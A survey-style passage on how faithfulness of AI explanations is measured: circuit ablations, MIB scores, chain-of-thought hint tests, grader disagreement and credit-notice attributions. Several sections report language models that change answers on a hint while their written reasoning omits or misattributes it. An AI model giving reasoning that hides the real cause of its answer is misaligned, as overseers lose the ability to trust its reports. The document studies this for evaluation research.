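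Circuit faithfulness is close to the sufficiency gap, but it uses components instead of input features and takes the absolute value of the difference. "Completeness" here is unrelated to additivity. If $K$ is empty, its formula is the faithfulness gap. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the formula tests whether removing the circuit also removes the performance, which is nearly what comprehensiveness tests for features. The requirement is new in that it also covers every set in between, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Minimality is also new in this form, and it detects useless components, which comprehensiveness cannot do.

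A circuit can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that lacked several groups of heads. The simpler circuit had a gap of 0.1, which made it more faithful than the full one by that measure, but random choices of $K$ easily showed that it was incomplete.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found no two were the same. They then retested the circuit from Wang and colleagues, measuring the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

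The original method had given a score of 87 per cent. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections, rather than whole heads, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100 per cent. They consider this setting the best match for the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they ablated every position. Scores also fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, although for connections this drop was not statistically significant.

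The gap of 0.46 and the figure of 87 per cent express the same result, the first as a difference and the second as a ratio. The two measures can rank circuits for different tasks in opposite orders, because a gap of 0.46 would be 46 per cent of the performance of a model with a logit difference of 1. Miller and colleagues tested whether it matters if the averaging is done before or after computing the percentage. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89 per cent. Computing the percentages first gives 75 and 200, which average 138. In the real data, averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores, and a few sentences had values in the tens of thousands of per cent.

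The choice of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues used a tiny network that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the symbols. Replacing that signal with the one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection does not belong in the circuit under this ablation, but it does under zero ablation, which erases the positions. Three automatic search methods had failed to recover the full circuit defined by zero ablation, though the methods replaced activations with those from other inputs. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once it was defined using the same replacement and two of the methods had been adapted to ablate connections.

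### When a circuit outperforms the model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, observe that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the components that help a model do a task. The other is to find every component with a strong effect, including those that make the answer worse. The circuit in GPT-2, for example, contains heads that push against the correct name. The benchmark starts from a ratio:

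$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit and the model have the same logit difference, so unlike the gap in Wang and colleagues' formula, a value near zero is bad. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections that a circuit contains, and derive two measures:

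$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures recovered performance, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from matching the model, so 0 is best. If no circuit outperforms the model, CMD equals 1 − CPR, and the two measures rank methods identically. For example, random circuits in GPT-2 had a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75.

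The measures give different results when a circuit outperforms the full model. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4, and ablating everything reduces it to 0. Some of the model's heads lower the logit difference. Method A leaves them out, and its circuits reach 6 at every size below the full model. Method B includes them, and its circuits reach 3.6.

| Method | $f$ | CPR (high is good) | CMD (low is good) |
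|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A is better by CPR and B by CMD. A developer would choose A to learn what helps the model answer correctly, or B to learn how the model actually arrives at its output, including any uncertainty.

The benchmark's results contain similar reversals. On multiple-choice questions with the model Llama-3.1, a method that scores individual neurons had the best CPR (1.87), but its CMD of 0.33 was far from the best (0.09). But the two columns describe different circuits, because Mueller and colleagues keep the components with the highest scores for CPR and those with the highest absolute scores for CMD. This explains how one method could have a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the names task with the model Gemma-2, when a single set of circuits with an average $f$ of 3.20 would have a CMD of at least 2.20.

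Later papers may report only one of the two, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does with CMD. Other papers still report a single "faithfulness" score. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit for the names task scored −0.12 on sentences with the names in the same order as in the sentences used to find it, and 0.20 on sentences with the names in the other order.

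*MIB* also uses "faithfulness" for a third quantity, in a separate part of the benchmark that tests hypotheses about a model's algorithm. Suppose researchers believe that a model adds numbers by carrying the one, and that they have found where it stores the carry. They give the model 17 + 25 but replace its stored carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0. The hypothetical algorithm now returns 32 instead of 42, and the hypothesis gains support if the model does too. Faithfulness is the share of such trials in which the two agree. This extends the old comparison between a surrogate and a model by changing the internals of both, which can expose a surrogate that gets the right outputs in a different way from the model.

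### What counts as unfaithful reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the main tests of whether such reasoning, or an explanation given after the answer, is faithful.

| Test | What researchers do | Unfaithful if | Closest older measure |
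|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | add a hint to the question | the answer changes and the text does not mention the hint | Sensitivity(a) |
| Early answering | cut the reasoning short | the answer stays the same | comprehensiveness |
| Filler tokens | replace the reasoning with dots | the answer stays the same | comprehensiveness |
| Adding mistakes | insert an error into the reasoning | the answer stays the same | none |
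| Paraphrasing | reword the start of the reasoning | the answer changes | robustness, but of the answer |
| Input from explanation | build a new input from the stated reasons | the answer changes | sufficiency gap |
| Input importance | compare which input words affect the answer and the explanation | the two differ | none |

The hint test applies an old axiom, Sensitivity(a), to written explanations. The axiom requires a non-zero score for a feature that changes the output on its own, and the hint test requires the explanation to mention such a feature. A related test inserts ordinary words into the input instead of a hint.

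Early answering and filler tokens resemble comprehensiveness less closely, because they remove the explanation itself rather than parts of the input. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) traces checks of this kind to the removal tests for attributions. It adds that the older tests recorded how far the model's score fell, while the newer ones often record only whether the answer changed.

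Reasoning can fail these removal tests even when it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. If a model can recall that 3! is 6, deleting "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" leaves its answer unchanged, and the reasoning is classed as unfaithful even if the model did multiply the numbers. Parcalabescu and Frank similarly object that using these tests means assuming that the model needs its written reasoning to answer correctly.

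Some papers also use "faithfulness" to mean robustness. The 2025 survey *Towards Transparent AI* lists under faithfulness two tests of whether importance scores stay stable when the input or the model's configuration changes. An explanation that never changed would pass both tests even if it misrepresented the model.

### Several tests on the same models

Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests on 11 openly available models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI examples that each test counted as faithful. In e-SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

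| Test | LLaMA 2-7b | LLaMA 2-7b-chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 100 |

The chat version of LLaMA 2 scores better on the hint and paraphrasing tests, and the base version scores better on the other three. GPT-2 scores only 0 or 100 because it gives the same answer despite the changes, which counts as a success on some tests and a failure on others. The results provide little evidence about current models, because the models tested are old, the base version of LLaMA 2 was no more accurate than guessing, and most of the tests gave quite different results when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated them. But GPT-2's scores follow from the tests' definitions, so any model that never changed its answer would get the same ones.

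Studies also use two different denominators for the hint test. Parcalabescu and Frank count all examples, so a model that ignores every hint scores 100 per cent. Other studies count only the cases where the hint changed the answer. If a hint changes 20 answers out of 100 and the model mentions it in 10 of those 20 cases, the first method gives 90 per cent and the second gives 50 per cent.

Recent papers score the same tests in further ways. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applied four tests (early answering, filler tokens, added mistakes and paraphrasing) and scored each in three ways. Two of these scores, the change in a probability and the change in its logarithm, ranked the texts almost identically, with correlations of 0.92 or more. For added mistakes, their correlation with the third score was only 0.48, a level at which two scores typically put about a third of all pairs of texts in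 opposite orders.

*CASE* (2026) reports four measures of faithfulness, three where a higher score is better and one where a lower score is better. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses two measures. Under the first, an explanation is faithful if the model changes its answer when the explanation is edited to support a different one, and the new answer matches the edit. The second averages three scores and labels the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful, so about 25 per cent count as faithful however good or bad the explanations are.

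### Who decides whether the text mentions the hint?

Even a single test can give very different faithfulness rates depending on the grader. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, and three automatic graders judged the same texts from these cases. The first searched for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used these patterns and had three language models vote on the texts without a match. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

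| | Patterns | Patterns and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hints | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Opinion of a user or expert | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models according to the second grader and seventh according to Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. (Young's rates for the patterns are not fully consistent. Weighted by the number of cases, the rates for the five types of hint average about 82 per cent, not 74.4. The rates for the other two graders do add up, so the comparison between them is safer.)

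The graders disagreed most over hints phrased as opinions. In 883 of these 2,034 cases, the second grader judged the text faithful and Claude did not, while the reverse happened only twice. For example, a model might write that a professor suggested B and then that its own analysis also led to B. The patterns detect a mention of the hint, but Claude looks for dependence on the hint and finds a claim of independent analysis.

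Young considers both readings defensible. But in these data the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the hint, so a text that credits the new answer to independent analysis probably leaves out the real cause. This favours the stricter reading in such cases. It does not show that Claude applied that reading correctly, because Young had no human judgments to check the graders against.

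The choice of grader matters most when people compare papers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-authors reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time. For a model of the same name, Young reported 74.8 per cent with Claude as the grader and 94.8 per cent with patterns and a vote. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the grader alone may not explain the gap. *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study, uses Claude's verdicts as its main results and reports rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the 12 models.

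### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model, but the tests only change the model's input and check whether its outputs are consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency and consider it necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could pass every test by producing its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree, but the explanations would not describe how it produced the answers.

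A correct explanation can also fail a test. An inserted word may shift the model's attention to another part of the input, which then changes the answer. An explanation that names that other part, but not the inserted word, would fail.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input's influence on the answer with its influence on the explanation. It uses SHAP to compute each input word's share of the contributions to both, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

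$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\cos\big(c^{\text{answer}},\,c^{\text{explanation}}\big)$$

Suppose a language model reads the loan file, and late payments, income and debt contribute shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to its answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to its explanation. CC-SHAP is then 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is a new quantity because it compares two outputs of the same model, while older measures compare an explanation with a model. Parcalabescu and Frank say it, too, measures self-consistency, although they think it comes closer to the model's internal workings. The measure also ignores what the explanation says, so a model could rely on the same input words for both outputs and still misstate their role.

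*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes a different step, the inference that reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. It argues that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because a short text cannot include everything that influenced the answer. The paper applies other measures, including filler tokens, to texts that failed the hint test, and many of them count as faithful, over half in some models. The tests therefore give conflicting results, but the filler test shows only that the answer depended on the text. A model that used the hint to pick an answer and then wrote a false argument for it could also change its answer once the argument was removed.

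Researchers can test Parcalabescu and Frank's claim on the edited models in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, where they know which of two written explanations is faithful. If a test that uses only outputs nearly always scored that explanation higher, its scores would be evidence about the model's internal process after all, at least for the kinds of edits researchers can make.

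Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that future work could study the inner workings of models directly. Research on circuits already does this, but its scores still depend on the type of ablation, the formula and the sentences used. Looking inside the model removes their objection about self-consistency, but researchers still have to choose which quantity to compute and call "faithfulness".

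## Is the disagreement about words or about what should be measured?

A shared glossary would help when papers use different names for one formula, as they do with "completeness" and "summation-to-delta", but not when two reasonable formulas for faithfulness rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because the general requirement that an explanation be accurate about the model is incomplete, and people have to complete it differently for different uses.

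### Three measures, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures "rank-non-equivalent" if they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders in at least one case. Their proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent uses a single model with four features. The model scores 20 when all four features keep their own values. Resetting one feature to the baseline lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. When only two features keep their values, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

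| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one measure. The first predicts all four single-feature drops exactly, but its top two features alone preserve almost none of the score, so it ranks last on the other two. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

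### One form for eight measures

To find out where the measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues write each of them in the same form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation. The distribution $\nu$ determines the comparisons $\omega$, which specify the altered inputs $x'$ to compare with the original. The assessment rule $\ell$ sets how much the model's response to an altered input counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number.

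Four conditions keep these parts separate. Researchers must not use the model's outputs to choose the altered inputs. The assessment may use the model only through $s(x)$ and $s(x')$. The aggregation may use only the assessments, and if these are single numbers, improving one must never lower the total. Finally, the explanation must affect the comparisons or the assessments. A rewritten measure must also rank all explanations as the original does, though its values may be on a different scale.

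For the loan attribution, the comparisons in AOPC are five versions of the applicant's file, with the top zero, one, two, three or four features reset to the average applicant's values. The assessment is the drop in the refusal score, which is 0, 0.10, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.20 respectively. The aggregation is the mean of these drops, 0.13. If only the comparison with two features reset is kept, AOPC becomes comprehensiveness, so the two measures differ only in their comparisons.

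| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random perturbations | a small squared error in the predicted change | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of one size reset | larger drops for sets with larger summed scores | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | a large drop | single value |
| AOPC | top features replaced, step by step | a large drop | mean |
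| PGI | noise added to the top features | a large change in either direction | mean |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | a small drop | single value |
| Insertion curve | top features restored, step by step | a high score | mean |
| PGU | noise added to the other features | a small change in either direction | mean |

The division into parts is not unique, because a step in a calculation can sometimes move from the assessment to the aggregation. But the division still lets two research groups say exactly which choice they disagree about.

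### Rival concepts, specifications or instruments?

Shanklin and colleagues borrow from the theory of measurement in the social sciences to distinguish three possible sources of disagreement.

Researchers may hold rival concepts of the same property, as people do with fairness and privacy. One researcher might call an explanation faithful only if it describes the model's internal computation, while another might call it faithful if removing the features it names lowers the model's score.

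Researchers may instead share a concept that is too general to measure until someone specifies it for a particular setting. Or they may agree on the exact quantity but use different instruments, each with its own errors, like two thermometers that give slightly different readings of the same temperature. In that case, they can check whether the readings converge.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the second source, different specifications of one incomplete requirement, and give two arguments. The first relies on the rewritten measures. All eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy and differ only in which claim they test and how. Each rewritten measure also reproduces the original ranking exactly, so the differences lie in the quantities measured, not in measurement error.

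The same explanation can be read as making different claims. The rationale "late payments and income" for a loan refusal could mean that the refusal depends on these two features, or that they would be enough for a refusal. An attribution could predict how much the output changes when each feature is changed, rank the features, or only identify the top few. Evaluators have to decide which claim an explanation makes before they can check whether it is accurate.

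This second argument is stronger because the first is partly circular. The four conditions allow only measures that use the model's outputs, so a test based on the model's internal computation could not have been among the eight. The standard those eight share is therefore not evidence against rival concepts. Such concepts exist in research on language models, where Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests using only outputs do not measure faithfulness.

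Exact rewriting also doesn't rule out that two metrics are different instruments for measuring the same thing. Two intelligence tests have different scoring formulas, but writing both out exactly would not show that the tests have different targets. Shanklin and colleagues concede that some choices, such as the baseline, may be matters of specification in one setting and of measurement in another.

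They also limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for single predictions. They leave out ROAR, as well as counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different output.

### What must a bank tell a refused applicant?

Shanklin and colleagues use adverse action notices to show how a setting can narrow the choice. Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, US creditors have had to state the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Creditors must include every factor that was a principal reason, but they need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

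In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule amended other parts of Regulation B, but neither changed the duty to give accurate reasons.

The notices discourage discrimination by requiring creditors to give their real reasons instead of harmless pretexts. They also show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their finances or correct errors in their records.

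The case study concerns a procedure that Vijayan Nair and co-authors at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shapley values then divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile just above the bank's approval threshold, because a notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it. Nair and colleagues allow such a profile, but their example uses a stronger one, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

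The main reason given for refusing the loan depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The average applicant has a repayment score of 0.62, and the required score is 0.55. Suppose that applicants who barely pass are like the average applicant but have two late payments, which lowers their score to 0.57. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 0.05 for late payments and 0.06 for income, so a notice with one reason would list income. Compared with the average applicant, she loses 0.10 for late payments and 0.06 for income, so the notice would list late payments.

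The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, and the other compares her with all applicants. The rules allow both, so the purposes of the notice support a reference near the passing score more clearly than the rules do.

The law is less helpful when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the bank had recorded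 the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo procedure ranks notices in the same order as a variant of faithfulness correlation:

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D\sim\kappa}\Big(s(x)-s(x_{D^c}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Big)$$

$N$ is the set of $k$ factors that the notice names, $D$ is a set of factors reset to the reference, and $\kappa$ weights the possible sets. With four factors, each set of one or three factors gets twice the weight of each pair. The notice that names delinquency and inquiries scores 0.69, and one that names the two interacting factors scores 0.43.

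Other measures give different answers. Comprehensiveness ranks delinquency and credit use above delinquency and inquiries, because resetting the first pair lowers the score by 7 and resetting the second lowers it by only 5.5. The sufficiency gap ranks the second pair higher (4 against 6.5). Neither the text of the law nor its purposes settle which ranking identifies the "principal reasons". Choosing factors by their individual effects does not always work either. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, resetting only one changes nothing, so the notice would name neither.

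The case study therefore supports the choice of reference, but Shanklin and colleagues leave the justification of the assessment and aggregation rules to future work. They also assume that the model and its threshold determine the loan decision without a loan officer.

### Shared names or several measures?

Subhash and colleagues want to establish standard terms and formulas first, but they do not want a single formula for each property. Their survey describes how different formulas may suit different contexts. Their disagreement with Shanklin and colleagues is therefore mostly about what to do first.

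Some benchmarks already use several measures deliberately. *BAGEL* (2022), which tests explanations of graph neural networks, argues that no single measure of faithfulness works for every dataset and type of explanation. It uses a measure called RDT-fidelity, and adapts comprehensiveness and sufficiency for explanations that consist only of nodes or edges.

Clear labels matter more when several measures are accepted, because whoever reports a score has more freedom to choose a flattering one. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) warn that a bank could overstate the faithfulness of its explanations by withholding the settings used to measure it. They tested three graph networks that supply their own explanations, including LECI and GSAT. When the perturbations included swapping the unselected part of a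 graph with that of another graph, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT scored 78. When the perturbations only deleted edges, GSAT came first with 84 and LECI scored 82. The margins are small, but the order depended on the type of perturbation, which the word "sufficiency" does not specify.

### Are some measures too unreliable to use?

A more pessimistic view is that the measures do not work. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), whom Shanklin and colleagues quote, claim in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They trained decision trees to predict a number from images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, so anyone can see which pixels it used. They treated the resulting explanations as perfect and checked whether four measures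 scored them as perfect.

| Measure | Expected value | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Single-feature correlation | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

The results are weaker evidence against the measures than they appear, because the values expected for a perfect explanation are doubtful. AOPC, for example, has no fixed value for a perfect explanation. The explanations also weight each pixel by impurity, which measures how mixed the training examples are at a split in the tree. Impurity need not match the pixel's effect on a particular prediction, so a correct list of pixels could have a correlation below 1 and an infidelity above 0 even if the measures worked perfectly.

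Miró-Nicolau and colleagues assume that there is one true explanation and that every measure should identify it. That assumption fails if a tree's explanation can mean several different things. Their comparison of backgrounds is more informative. Faithfulness correlation fell sharply on textured images, where blacked-out pixels look less natural, although the two datasets also had different trees. They write that all four measures gave poorer results on these images, but AOPC rose slightly.

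Azzolin and colleagues give a clearer example of a faulty measure, Fidelity+, which is the drop in the output when the explanation is removed. It cannot detect useless edges in an explanation. Suppose a network classifies a node using only its direct neighbours. Deleting the one edge that matters has the same effect as deleting it along with a hundred irrelevant ones. A variant that deletes a random share of the explanation's edges has the same weakness, because the chance of deleting the important edge does not depend on how many others the explanation contains.

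They therefore delete a fixed number of edges, so that irrelevant edges in an explanation lower the chance of deleting an important one. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, the score on the random-share variant barely changed (18 and 21), but the score on their own measure fell from 54 to 34. The older measures are defective for anyone who wants to penalise useless edges, whatever the context. They may still suit someone who wants to know only whether the explanation contains the important edges.

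### Is faithfulness always worth pursuing?

Azzolin and colleagues question whether faithfulness is always "a sensible design goal", but their argument that only the whole graph can be perfectly faithful applies only to injective networks, which never map different inputs to the same internal representation. It also assumes a strict definition of faithfulness, in which no change outside the explanation may affect the model's output and every change inside it must.

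When an injective network classifies single nodes instead of whole graphs, the strictly faithful explanation is smaller but no more informative. In a two-layer network that classifies atoms in a molecule, information travels at most two bonds, so the explanation for an atom always contains everything within two bonds of it, whatever the network has learned. A chemist can't use it to distinguish this network from any other with the same design.

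The proof does not apply to modular networks, which select a part of the graph and then predict from it. Azzolin and colleagues also point out that explanations of injective networks can be informative if they are only approximately faithful. The result is therefore an argument only against demanding perfectly faithful explanations of certain networks.

The same paper argues that faithfulness is essential for networks meant to work on new kinds of data. If a network selects the right part of a graph but its prediction still depends on the rest, a change in the rest can alter the prediction. Three of the four researchers also contributed to a later paper, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, which introduces a measure of faithfulness meant to expose explanations unrelated to how the network reached its answer, including ones that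 an attacker has planted to hide the use of sensitive attributes.

### What renaming cannot fix

Even perfect terminology could not reconcile incompatible requirements. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) proves two results about feature importance scores. Both start from $\nu(S)$, the contribution of a set of features $S$ to a prediction.

The first result concerns single cases and whole datasets. Harel and colleagues require the value of a set for the whole dataset to be the average of its values for the individual cases, and they require the same of each feature's importance. For whole datasets, they add three requirements from earlier work. A feature must be at least as important as what it adds to all the others, deleting other features must not raise its importance, and the scores must be as low as these two rules allow. Only one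 score meets all three:

$$\mathrm{MCI}(i)=\max_{S\not\ni i}\big(\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\big)$$

This is the largest gain from adding feature $i$ to any set of other features. The proof uses two cases and two features, for example two customers, each with an income and a debt.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of income alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of debt alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
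| Value of both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| MCI of income | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MCI of debt | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The customers' own scores average 1 for income and 1.5 for debt, but the scores computed from the average values are 0.5 and 1. (The printed proof gives 1.25 instead of 1.5, which does not affect the conclusion.) The contradiction arises because income helps most in combination with debt for one customer and alone for the other, and the average of two maximums can differ from the maximum of the averages.

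Shapley values avoid this contradiction because the importance of income is 0.5 whether one averages before or after computing it. But they split credit between duplicate features, so deleting one duplicate can raise the importance of the other. This violates the deletion rule, so a researcher has to give up one of the two requirements.

The second result concerns how a feature's importance in a model relates to its importance in the data. Harel and colleagues require that a feature have the same importance in a perfectly predictive model as in the data, and that any feature a model ignores score zero. Suppose a bank's files record late payments in two identical columns, and one perfect model uses only the first column while another uses only the second. Each column scores zero in the model that ignores it, so both must score zero in the data, even though either column alone determines the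 outcome.

To turn this into a formal contradiction, the proof also assumes that any set of features with some value contains at least one important feature. Harel and colleagues say this follows from the SHAP formula. It does if adding a feature never lowers the value, but not in general. For example, two features that are worth 1 each alone and 0 together both have a Shapley value of 0.

If papers used separate names, such as "importance in the model" and "importance in the data", fewer readers would expect the two to match. But a bank that wanted one score for both purposes still could not have it. The results apply only to importance scores, not to measures of faithfulness, and Harel and colleagues do not claim that their requirements are the only reasonable ones.

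*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about rankings. If two features are closely correlated, one model may rank the first higher and another the second. No ranking can then be faithful to both models, stay the same for both, and be "complete", a term the paper uses in another sense, to mean that the ranking orders every pair. Allowing ties removes the contradiction, but a bank with room for only one of the two features in its notice would still have to choose.

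## What has been proposed to fix the terminology, and has it worked?

Renaming could stop readers from mistaking one formula for another, though it cannot reconcile incompatible requirements. Some researchers have classified existing measures by property, others have put them into shared software, and a 2026 proposal gives authors a form for documenting them. These efforts have made measures easier to find and run, but they have not produced a shared vocabulary. The classifications use different names and put the same measure under different properties, and there is little evidence that later papers have adopted their terms.

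### How researchers built the schemes

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta and colleagues built Co-12, their list of twelve properties, by grouping different terms for similar ideas in earlier writing on what makes an explanation good. They tried to keep the overlap between properties small. They then sorted 29 kinds of automated test under the twelve properties. The tests came from 361 papers published at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020.

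Subhash and colleagues started with published formulas and sorted them under robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups).

Dembinsky and colleagues also started from the measures but searched more widely. Their framework, VXAI, covers 362 publications. They merged measures that work in similar ways into 41 groups and classified the groups by the quality tested, the type of explanation and the context of the evaluation.

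| | Co-12 | Harvard survey | VXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence, controllability | robustness, faithfulness, complexity, homogeneity | parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency, efficiency |
| Plausibility | a property, named "coherence" | not a property | a property |
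| Fairness between groups | out of scope | part of homogeneity | no heading of its own |
| Meaning of "explanation" | what the user sees | what the user sees | the process that produces it |

The last row shows that the schemes also disagree on what "explanation" means. In VXAI, Dembinsky and colleagues use the word only for the algorithm and call the output, such as a list of scores, the "explanans". So a "consistent explanation" is a consistent algorithm in VXAI but a consistent output in the other two schemes.

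Subhash and colleagues say that precise definitions let them unify the twelve properties of Co-12 into four, but their list is shorter partly because it leaves some properties out. Correctness and much of completeness become faithfulness, continuity becomes part of robustness, and compactness becomes part of complexity. However, confidence, which concerns information about certainty, appears only in a closing list of other properties, and none of the four covers controllability, which concerns whether users can correct or interact with an explanation. Homogeneity is an addition, because Nauta and colleagues had excluded fairness.

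The disagreement over plausibility is more substantive. Subhash and colleagues argue that an implausible explanation either misrepresents the model, and so lacks faithfulness, or correctly shows that the model does something odd, and so has succeeded. This argument is convincing if the goal is to learn about the model, as with the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark. Accepting it would also disqualify a lot of published evidence. Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' survey that introduced an explanation method, 73 tested exactly one property quantitatively, and that property was often coherence.

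### The same measure under different properties

Co-12 and the Harvard survey classify several familiar measures differently. In Co-12, a measure can count towards more than one property, so the table gives only its main one.

| Measure | Co-12 | Harvard survey |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between a surrogate and the model | completeness | faithfulness |
| Comprehensiveness | completeness | faithfulness |
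| Deletion curve | correctness | faithfulness |
| Change in the explanation after randomising the model's weights | correctness | robustness |
| Entropy of the attribution | covariate complexity | complexity |

Comprehensiveness removes all the important features at once, while the deletion curve removes them step by step. A paper that reported both could claim to have tested two properties under Co-12, but under the Harvard scheme it would have tested one property twice. Co-12's closest test to comprehensiveness checks whether the model's decision changes, whereas comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls.

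Co-12 classifies the randomised-weights test better than the Harvard survey does. The survey puts it under robustness, where a small change is normally good, but in this test a large change is good, so a reader who sees only the heading could misread the result. However, Co-12 oddly separates this test from its companion, in which researchers retrain the model on shuffled labels. It puts the companion test under "contrastivity", the quality of distinguishing one outcome from another.

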